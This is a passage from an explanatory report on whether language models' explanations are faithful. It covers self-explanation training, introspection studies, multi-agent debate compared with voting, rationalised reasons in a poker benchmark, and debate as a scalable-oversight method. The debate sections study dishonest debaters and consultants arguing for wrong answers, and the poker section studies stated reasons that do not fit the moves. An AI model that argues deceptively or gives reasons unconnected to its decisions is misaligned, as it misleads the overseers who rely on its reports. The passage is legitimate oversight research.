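The model's explanations also followed behaviour it had learned separately. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects, without explanations. Its explanations of how removing a hint would change its answers were then correct 90.5% of the time for those questions and 79.8% of the time for nonsense questions it had never seen. In other experiments, they added ordinary chat data or empathetic dialogues that make models more inclined to agree with users, and the explanations changed along with the behaviour. This could help developers notice unintended side effects of training by asking the model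 about its behaviour.

When swapping activations moved the model's answer, it usually moved the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This gives a clue to how coupling works, since the model seems to use much of the same computation to answer a question and to say how it would answer it.

It is less clear when coupling fails. When the explanations contained random errors, coupling appeared only if at least about 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared, with lower accuracy, when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose answer key agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Guo and colleagues say their account is incomplete. The training also needs a model whose behaviour varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever role the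 user claims to have, it can learn to say "my answer wouldn't change" every time without learning anything about itself. Each model was trained on only one task, so the results don't show that it could explain its behaviour more generally.

### Does the model know something that others can't?

People can know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes this asymmetry as privileged access. For a language model, privileged access would mean that its reports draw on internal states that an outside observer can't access. Accurate reports alone can't show that a model has it. Comsa and Shanahan found that a language model could correctly identify its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, from a sentence it had just written, but another model could identify it equally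 well by reading the sentence.

The evidence is mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, even without special training. Mayne and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, because a model's own explanations helped their predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

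Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it also represents its own internal states as such. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold would give accurate reports that depend on internal states, but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues rechecked two lines of research that had reported positive results. In the first, models were given sentences about everyday actions and learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the input words, and these did as well as the models or better. When they built labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level reached by always choosing the most common label.

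The second line of research began with Lindsey, who inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude models sometimes did, and could sometimes name the concept. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which ordinary text in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anything being inserted into its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an insertion in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They may have detected something odd without being able to tell where it came from. The Claude model in the original study wasn't available outside Anthropic, so these results don't show whether it would have made the same mistake.

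The results of Li and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues fall between these positions. Both studies compared a model with another explainer trained on the same questions, so clues in the input can't account for the whole advantage. But a model could do well on the hint questions by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting the result, which only requires running its usual process on a different question. Singh and colleagues make the same point about Binder and colleagues' experiment, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

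A loan applicant has more use for knowing what to ask a model than for knowing whether it is introspecting. If a suitably trained model is good at predicting its own answers, "Would you have lent to me if I'd had six years of credit history?" is a better question than "What was going through your mind?" Most of the evidence that models can answer the first kind of question accurately comes from small models trained on such questions. Before that training, Guo and colleagues' model got only 14% to 18% of them right.

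### Checking a reason during the exchange

An engineer can also check the answer to the first question. If the model's explanation for refusing the applicant is her short credit history, the engineer can lengthen the history, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The engineer should do this in a new conversation, because the model might otherwise make a decision that fits its earlier statement. If the decisions vary between runs, the engineer should run the original and altered applications several times each and compare how often the model refuses them.

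Changing one factor may not be enough to test an explanation. Suppose the model would refuse anyone with a short credit history or a low income, and the applicant has both. If the engineer lengthens only the credit history, the model will still refuse her, even though her short history was a reason for the refusal. The engineer has to change each factor separately and then both together, and should also change details the model didn't mention, such as the address.

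Some claims are about the process, such as the claim that the model calculated the applicant's monthly repayments before deciding. Changing the input can't confirm this, because a model could react to her income in the same way without calculating any repayments. The engineer can look for the repayment figure in the activations, then replace it with another applicant's figure to see whether the decision changes. This requires access to the model's internals and much more work, so it makes sense to reserve it for important claims.

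The applicant or the engineer can tell the model that changing the address reversed its decision and ask for a new explanation. That explanation needs a fresh test, because a model can easily write a reason that fits the one result it has just seen.

Both research groups that trained models to explain themselves expect inspective methods to remain necessary. Li and colleagues say that users must check self-descriptions against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high. The check should also use a different method from the one that supplied the training answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' work on film reviews, a network learned to satisfy the measure used in its training, but its results on other measures barely changed. Similarly, a model trained to predict the effects of removing hints could be accurate about hints and wrong about everything else.

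## Agents exchanging explanations with each other

An engineer who doubts a language model's reasons can also ask other language models, or copies of the same one, to respond to them, as in multi-agent debate. Developers use debate mainly to get more accurate answers, but it also produces a written discussion that a person could read to find out how the group reached its answer.

### How a debate runs

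Suppose five agents, all copies of the same model, receive the same maths problem. Each agent first solves it alone, and the answers can differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. In each round of debate, every agent receives the problem again, together with responses from the previous round, and writes a new response. The agents write simultaneously, so none can react to another's response from the same round. After the last round, a program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one.

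Debates differ mainly in who reads what:

- In the open (or decentralised) form, every agent reads all the responses.
- In the sparse form, each agent reads only some of them, which makes the debate cheaper.
- In the centralised form, one agent collects the others' responses and writes an updated one for the group.

In the open form, the amount of reading grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents who each read the other four responses read 20 in total per round, and ten agents would read 90. Unlike the parties in PXP, the agents don't tag their messages, so an agent can change its answer without saying whether the reason was a peer's argument, a peer's answer or a fresh calculation.

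Early researchers were optimistic about debate between agents. Du and colleagues claimed in the title of a 2023 paper that debate improves factuality and reasoning in language models, and others added roles, personas and mixed teams of models. But five agents produce five answers before they read each other's, and a vote on those answers may already be more accurate than a single agent. A fair test therefore has to compare debate with that vote.

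### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, with five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and people's preferences between chatbot replies. All five agents ran on the same small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
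|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Open debate, two rounds | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Open debate, five rounds | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Centralised debate, five rounds | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Vote on the first answers, no debate | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The vote did better on average than every form of debate, with less computation. Extra rounds made the results worse in the open and sparse forms. Nine of Choi and colleagues' 18 debate averages are below the single agent's, including all six for the centralised form, although they write that debate consistently outperforms a single agent.

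The averages combine subjects with different results. On arithmetic, one Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, the vote 99%, and the two-round open debate only 76%. With Qwen, the vote's entire lead came from this benchmark and school maths. On the other five benchmarks together, the open debate led by 0.70 to 0.69. With Llama, the vote also led on those five together, by 0.66 to 0.65.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave similar results. On school maths, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, both far above the single agent's 75.7%. When the agents had different personas, including a "doctor" and a "psychologist", they scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of open debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. But the same kind of team did much worse than a vote on school maths.

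### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count. An agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one is right two thirds of the time. When an agent reads a round of responses, it adds one to the count of each answer it sees, including its own.

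When three such agents hold an open debate, two of their three answers will be right on average, so an agent's counts go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2. Its expected belief in the right answer is still two thirds, but the belief can change a lot in any one debate.

| Right answers among the three | Chance of this | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
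| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |
| **Average** | | **4/6** |

The general theorem covers any agent whose belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. If *p<sub>i,t</sub>* is agent *i*'s belief in the right answer after round *t*, and *N(i)* is the set of agents whose responses it reads, then

$$\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} p_{j,t-1} = p_{i,t-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t}\,] = p_{i,t-1},$$

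where the expectation takes the beliefs after the previous round as given. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The condition holds if the agents are identical and all read each other. It can fail for an agent that reads better-informed peers, which may be why mixed teams sometimes gain.

A vote, by contrast, is more accurate than the individual agents. Three agents who are each independently right two thirds of the time produce a correct majority in 20 of 27 cases, or 74%. If the same three debate for one round before voting, the counting model gives only 72%. By then they have all read the same answers, so if those answers were mostly wrong, all three lean toward the wrong answer.

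Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, put a number on this loss of independence. If *N* agents' answers have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as 1.7. This helps to explain why extra rounds can hurt, since every round gives the agents more text in common.

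Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right, even if each agent gives that answer less than half the time. By the same logic, if a particular wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the error more certain. A good argument from a minority would be most valuable in those cases.

The counting model can't represent such an argument, because a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one to the count of the answer they support. The theorem therefore describes exchanges of answers in which the reasons make no difference. Choi and colleagues suggest that, for open-ended tasks, the counts could measure how similar responses are in meaning, but that would still measure agreement rather than the quality of an argument.

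Real agents could depart from the model, so the researchers also tracked individual agents' average accuracy from round to round, which stayed roughly flat. So on these benchmarks, the two small models behaved on average much as they would have if the reasons had no effect. The average could also have stayed flat because good and bad arguments changed equally many answers.

An experiment with an impossible advantage shows how much room there is for improvement. Choi and colleagues froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, while the others could still change theirs. Average accuracy in Qwen's five-round open debates rose from 0.71 to 0.83. In practice nobody knows which answers to freeze, so they tried using the majority's answer as a stand-in. This raised two-round open debates from 0.73 to 0.76, still slightly below the plain vote. (The paper's two tables give slightly different averages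 for the same ordinary debate, 0.738 and 0.733.)

### When reasons can matter

In 2025 Hu and colleagues reached a more favourable result, using a theory in which the content of a response does count. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the two theories side by side. In Hu and colleagues' version, the agents try to identify a hidden concept *θ*, which might be the correct way to understand a problem. An agent weighs each candidate concept by how well it accounts for the question *x* and for every response *z<sub>j</sub>* that the agent has read:

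$$\text{weight}(\theta) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Suppose two concepts look equally likely at the start. Two agents give the wrong answer, each with a vague reason that would be twice as likely if the wrong concept were true. A third gives the right answer, with a derivation that would be ten times as likely if the right concept were true. A majority vote picks the wrong answer. An agent that weighs the responses gets odds of 10 to 4 for the right concept, or a probability of 71%.

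Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, debate can beat the opening vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other. They call this a correct seed. The result doesn't contradict the constant-belief theorem, because the two theories make different assumptions about how agents read each other's responses. But Hu and colleagues' theory assumes that agents judge evidence well. A language model that gave more weight to a fluent but wrong derivation than to a correct one would amplify the error.

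Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. They prove that the gain over the lead agent alone is at least the product of three numbers: how often the lead is unsure, how often the peer supplies a correct seed in those cases, and how much a seed raises the chance of a right answer. If the lead is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer supplies a seed half the time and a seed adds 20 points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting a peer without a seed does no harm on average. The arithmetic results above, where debating agents did worse than one agent, are a reason to check that assumption.

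#### Diversity and confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve both the agents' starting answers and how much weight they give each other. For variety, they drew ten answers and kept a set of five with as many distinct answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. In ordinary debates, more varied first answers were only very weakly correlated with larger gains (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

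They also had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. Language models tend to be overconfident, so reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for giving high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, and for reaching the right answer after reading the others' confidence. In the counting model, a more confident answer can then add more to the counts. In the example with three agents, the expected belief after one round would rise from 67% to 72% if wrong answers counted half as much as right ones.

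Zhu and colleagues tested two models on eight sets of questions, some of which overlapped. Debate with both diversity and confidence beat the majority vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points and about 2.5 on average. Debate with diversity alone lost to the vote in five of them. A version trained to pick the best answer from a diverse set, but without the reward for confidence, did worse than the full method in 15 of the 16, which is good evidence that the confidence training helps.

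The advantage over voting is less certain, because the full method drew ten first answers and the vote used five. The other agents can also use a confidence score to judge how much to trust an answer, but it doesn't include the reasons for that confidence, so these gains could come largely from weighting the votes better.

#### Training agents to criticise

Liu and colleagues looked more directly at what an agent does with reasons. They added a term to the counting model for private critique, which is the agent's own assessment of the responses it has read. If the critique spreads *m* extra counts over the answers, and an average of *b* of them go to the right answer, then its advantage is *δ* = *b* − *mp*, where *p* is the agent's current belief in the right answer. The expected belief after the round is

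$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{new}}\,] = p + \frac{\delta}{\text{total counts after the round}}.$$

In the earlier example, the agent had three counts and read three answers. If its critique adds three more counts, of which 2.4 go to the right answer on average, the advantage is 2.4 − 3 × ⅔ = 0.4, and the agent's expected belief rises from 0.667 to 0.711. A critique that only repeated the agent's existing belief would add two of its three counts to the right answer, leaving the expected belief unchanged. Even a good critique brings smaller gains each round, because the total number of counts keeps growing.

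To train this skill, the researchers had a model answer each maths problem several times, then showed it two of its responses, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model earned a reward if its next answer was right, and it still earned rewards for right first answers. The researchers trained a comparison model on the same problems without the disagreements.

| Qwen3-8B, average over four maths benchmarks | Vote of five | After one round of debate | Change |
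|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Training on disagreements | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Agents can learn to gain from reading each other, but debate may not be the best use of computing power. The same trained model averaged 65.0 with a vote and no debate, using 32 answers per problem on three of the benchmarks and four on the other. The debate used ten answers per problem, five before reading and five after, so the comparison is uneven. But on the benchmark where the vote used only four answers, the vote scored 88.4 and the debate 88.2.

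### What the transcript shows an onlooker

If agents debate only in text, the transcript contains everything that passed between them, which gives its reader an advantage over someone reading a single model's chain of thought. But the transcript doesn't show what each agent did with what it read. Suppose two agents assess a loan application, and one switches from refusing the loan to approving it, writing that the other's point about rent payments convinced it. This explanation is easy to read, but it is faithful only if the point about rent contributed to the switch. The agent might have switched just because the other one disagreed. An engineer could test this by deleting the point, leaving the other agent's answer in place, and running the step again to see whether the agent still switches.

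Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, did something similar on a large scale. They collected 41,330 transcripts from teams of three agents and sorted the content into five kinds. Two researchers labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the full set, matching the human labels 92% of the time in a check. The table compares two of their five set-ups, using the figures for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder. In "shared revision", which resembles open debate, the agents read all the responses and revise their own. In "opposing sides", two agents argue against each other and a third moderates. (Debates staged to inform a judge raise questions of their own.)

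| Share of messages that contain | Shared revision, maths | Shared revision, general questions | Opposing sides, maths | Opposing sides, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning towards it | 89% | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| A check of the reasoning or answer | 10% | 0.02% | 44% | 42% |
| A reference to another agent's message | 30% | 0.9% | 50% | 36% |
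| A statement that the answer is unchanged | 0.3% | 0% | 11% | 16% |

On general questions, agents in the shared set-up almost never checked any reasoning or mentioned each other. Their transcripts are closer to sets of separate solutions laid out as a discussion, and two fifths of those solutions give no reasons. They barely count as explanation exchanges under this report's definition. When agents were told to take opposing sides, they devoted much more of their text to engaging with what another agent had written.

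Chun and Ahmed then masked one kind of content at a time before the other agents could read it, and measured the change in accuracy. This applies the basic idea of feature attribution to messages. With Qwen2.5-32B, the general-purpose model they tested, hiding all the reasoning lowered accuracy by only about one point on each type of task, averaged over the five set-ups. In the two versions of shared revision, no change exceeded two points. Those agents did almost as well when they saw each other's answers without the reasons, as the counting model would predict, so the reasons were probably not what led the group to its answers.

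Some large effects don't show up in the averages. On maths, hiding the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.6 points when agents took turns in assigned roles, but raised it by 18.1 points when they took turns without roles. Chun and Ahmed conclude that reasoning is critical to collaboration, which fits the first result much better than the second. Their figures also need caution, because in one case hiding the reasoning reportedly added 70.4 points to an accuracy of 34.9%, which would bring it above 100%.

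They also tried requiring agents to give reasons, check them and refer to earlier messages, with up to three retries if something was missing. This corrected up to 86% of the cases that masking had caused to fail, which isn't surprising, because it restored the sort of content that masking had removed. Of the cases that had failed both with and without masking, it corrected between 4% and 30% on average, depending on the model and task. Some of those might have succeeded on any second attempt. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the required checks and references would make a transcript easier to follow.

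### Reasons that don't fit the moves

Benchmarks with one right answer give agents little reason to hide information. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used poker, where players keep their cards secret and must guess each other's plans. Six language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played against each other and against five programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, a model wrote a short reason for it and recorded the beliefs behind it. These notes were a record for an onlooker. The other players never saw them, so the players did not exchange explanations.

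Language-model auditors then compared each reason with the move and the state of the game, including an estimate of the player's chance of winning, which the player had also seen. They classed a reason as rationalised if it contradicted these facts, was implausible, or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. A separate program applied fixed rules.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the auditors | Rationalised, according to the fixed rules |
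|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After the fifth | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The players' stated reasons matched their moves least well when the game was most complicated, which is when an onlooker would most need them. Some of the increase in mismatches may come from the auditors, because Wang and colleagues report that the auditors agreed less with the rules after the shared cards appeared. The rules aren't a perfect standard either, since they flagged essentially every high-risk move, whatever reason the player gave.

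"Faithful" also has a limited meaning here. A reason counts as faithful if it fits the move and the cards, even if something else inside the model produced the move. An honest player's reason can fail this test if the player misjudges the hand.

The numerical part of the record is easier to test. Each model kept a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and used it when choosing a move. Wang and colleagues changed one score, for example from 0.50 to 0.92, and kept the rest of the situation the same. They repeated each condition 50 times to separate the effects of the change from randomness. The model chose a different move about a quarter of the time, and nearly 90% of the shifts went in the expected direction. This result is better evidence than a well-written reason because it shows that the recorded belief influenced play.

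An onlooker could still misread the profiles, because two agents can use the same word in their records and mean different things by it. The models came to rank the fixed-strategy players similarly for aggressiveness, which is visible in the players' bets, but their rankings for risk tolerance diverged.

### Finding the agent that went wrong

Someone who runs a team of agents at work usually has a narrower question about where a bad result came from. In a typical workflow, one agent searches for material, another writes and a third edits, and the log can be very long. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked with such systems. One complained that agents carry on to the end even when a step has clearly failed. Another said that in a team of five, perhaps only two had changed anything while the others were "just checking around".

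The XAGEN tool turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up step by step as the workflow runs. After each task, a language model checks whether the output meets the task's goals and gives a reason. The user can add comments, which are included in its next check, or edit an agent's instructions and run the workflow again.

Eight people tried to repair two workflows, one that designed web pages and one that wrote a survey of research papers. They used XAGEN and, for comparison, raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. These are opinions from a small group at the researchers' own organisation. The study didn't measure how quickly people found the faults or whether they correctly identified the agent responsible, but Wang and colleagues plan to add such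 measures.

Participants valued the judge for pointing them to the agent responsible, and some pasted the judge's reasons into the agents' instructions. But the judge receives only the task description, the expected output, any comments and the finished answer. It can detect that a table of papers lists authors and links without findings, but it can't determine whether the writing agent ignored its instructions or never received the findings from the agent before it. To find out, the user has to trace the inputs back through the flowchart, or change one agent and run everything again. One interviewee said they sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix.

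## Models arguing before a judge

Agents working towards a joint answer can agree without checking anything. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest that gives each agent a reason to look for the other's mistakes. They wanted to let people supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight.

In Irving and colleagues' game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner based on which one gave the most true and useful information. The judge's decisions are the reward in training, and a trained model can later answer questions without a debate. The original rules allow both models to give the same answer, but most later experiments assign them opposing answers, one right and one wrong, which makes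 it easy to score the judge.

### A false claim and its rebuttal

Suppose the two debaters are arguing about whether a borrower can repay a loan after one year without a fee, and only they can read the 40-page loan agreement. They can quote short extracts, and a program checks that each extract appears in the agreement.

The first debater has to defend "yes". It quotes clause 14, which lets the borrower repay in full at any time without charge. The second debater answers with clause 31, which suspends clause 14 for the first two years. To get round this, the first debater falsely claims that clause 31 covers only business loans. The second debater quotes the clause's next sentence, which applies it to all loans. The judge can now reject "yes" without reading the rest of the agreement.

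Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything the opponent might reveal, while the opponent needs to find only one place where the story fails. If so, training should reward honesty. But this depends on several conditions:

- The debaters can't fake the evidence. If the first debater could invent a sentence of clause 31, the judge would have two stories and no way to choose between them.
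- The debaters are about equally able, so that neither can tell a lie the other can't expose. Using two copies of one model helps.
- Each debater has to stick to the answer it first gave.
- The judge can recognise a refutation, and treats one exposed falsehood as decisive even if the same debater made other convincing points.

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the game, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't have to.

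### One adviser instead of two

A judge might do better after a debate simply because the debaters supplied quotations. To test whether the opposition itself helps, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy". In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant has the same access to the text as a debater and may write twice as much per round, so the judge can receive as much argument and evidence as in a debate. The main difference is that no opponent replies. In the loan example, a consultant defending "yes" would quote clause 14, and the judge would have to think to ask whether another clause limits it.

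That makes consultancy the fair baseline for testing whether an opposing explanation adds anything. Michael and colleagues chose it as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, it is also easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real advisers do. Some researchers therefore also test open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. They also need to know how well the judge does alone to find out whether consulting the models was worthwhile at all.

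### The first trials

In two early studies, debates between humans, limited to one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates, over questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but with language models as debaters. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive.

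| Who argued | Who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In 2023, debate between GPT-4 models did not make judges more accurate, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did.

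In 52% of the mistaken judgments after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. After debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater hadn't used important evidence, which happened in 46% of the mistaken judgments. Michael and colleagues expect greater skill to reduce the problem in debates and worsen the one in consultancies. This fits Khan and colleagues' results, in which model judges became more accurate as debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants were.

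Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, going beyond stories to include maths, logic, science and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 did most of the arguing, and the judges were language models of equal or lower ability. Debate beat consultancy on every set. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, but otherwise gave little or no advantage over it. When the models chose which answer to defend, a consultant convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate made the judge much better at spotting a wrong choice, but slightly less likely to accept a right one.

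### Newer models, and judges with opinions

The judges of the science fiction stories had no opinion beforehand, but two later trials used human judges who did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five conditions, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic.

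| Subject | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Science and technology (2026) | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy clearly held in the COVID-19 trial. People with mainstream views gained about seven points after debate and lost more than seven after consultancy, so a single adviser talked some of them out of correct beliefs.

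The 2026 trial is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate and none after consultancy, which isn't the same as a significant difference between the two. The debate group also started ten points lower, at 41%, which is below chance. Even if the debate only prompted people to guess again, their score would have risen towards 50%, and their final score wasn't far above that.

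Khan and colleagues found that, after a debate, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. This finding held only partly in 2026, when the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%.

The results also largely supported Kenton and colleagues' doubts about model judges. When Carro and colleagues tested judges without first planting a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from debate than people did.

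### Knowing more or reasoning better

Most of the strong results come from debates about a text hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this design because systems that reason better than people were hard to find in 2018, and debaters who know more than the judge could stand in for them. But a hidden text makes the judge's job unusually easy, because one genuine quotation can settle the debate, as clause 31 did, and the judge only has to read it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate. If debaters reason better than the judge instead of knowing more, the decisive point may be a step of reasoning that the judge can't follow.

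In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a gap in skill, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer chose and defended its own solution without a critic, so it was not forced to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

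The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and it rose mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong ones. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones only in the three pairings that benefited. The judges in those pairings also checked the critic's objections, while the judges in the other two tended to summarise them without checking. These differences may explain when a critic helps, but Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings and the three that benefited had more capable models.

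When they also removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the solution and one critique, the results didn't measurably change. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions during a debate added nothing, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a second, independent explanation, and much less from the exchange that follows. But people may still need the rebuttal. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the human judges' mistakes came when the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

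### Arguments too long to check

Even a judge who can check each step of an argument may not have time to check them all. Irving and colleagues propose having the debaters break the claim into parts until they disagree about one small enough for the judge to check.

Their example is counting the primes below a million. There are 78,498. Suppose a model gives the total as 78,500, and the judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count them all. The model must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The model then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

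In general, if *H* is the judge's procedure, *q* is the question and the *x*s are the debaters' statements in turn, the first debater can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

A model can guarantee a win if it has an opening statement and can answer whatever its opponent replies until the judge accepts its case. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one model's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy for real debates, since people aren't algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

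The splitting method requires the opponent to know which half is false. But in a long informal argument, an honest debater might be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. If it had to guess at each of 20 splits, it would reach a single faulty step about once in a million debates. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

A related weakness of the original theory is that it lets the honest side do an unrealistic amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) with protocols in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. In 2025 they proposed prover-estimator debate, another protocol that splits claims repeatedly. It is meant to limit obfuscated arguments.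 These are mathematical results, and the human trials described here used ordinary debates that did not split claims this way.

The proofs also idealise the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat a person's judgments as correct by definition, although a real person can carry out a check wrongly. Its own guarantees therefore depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person applies the check wrongly.

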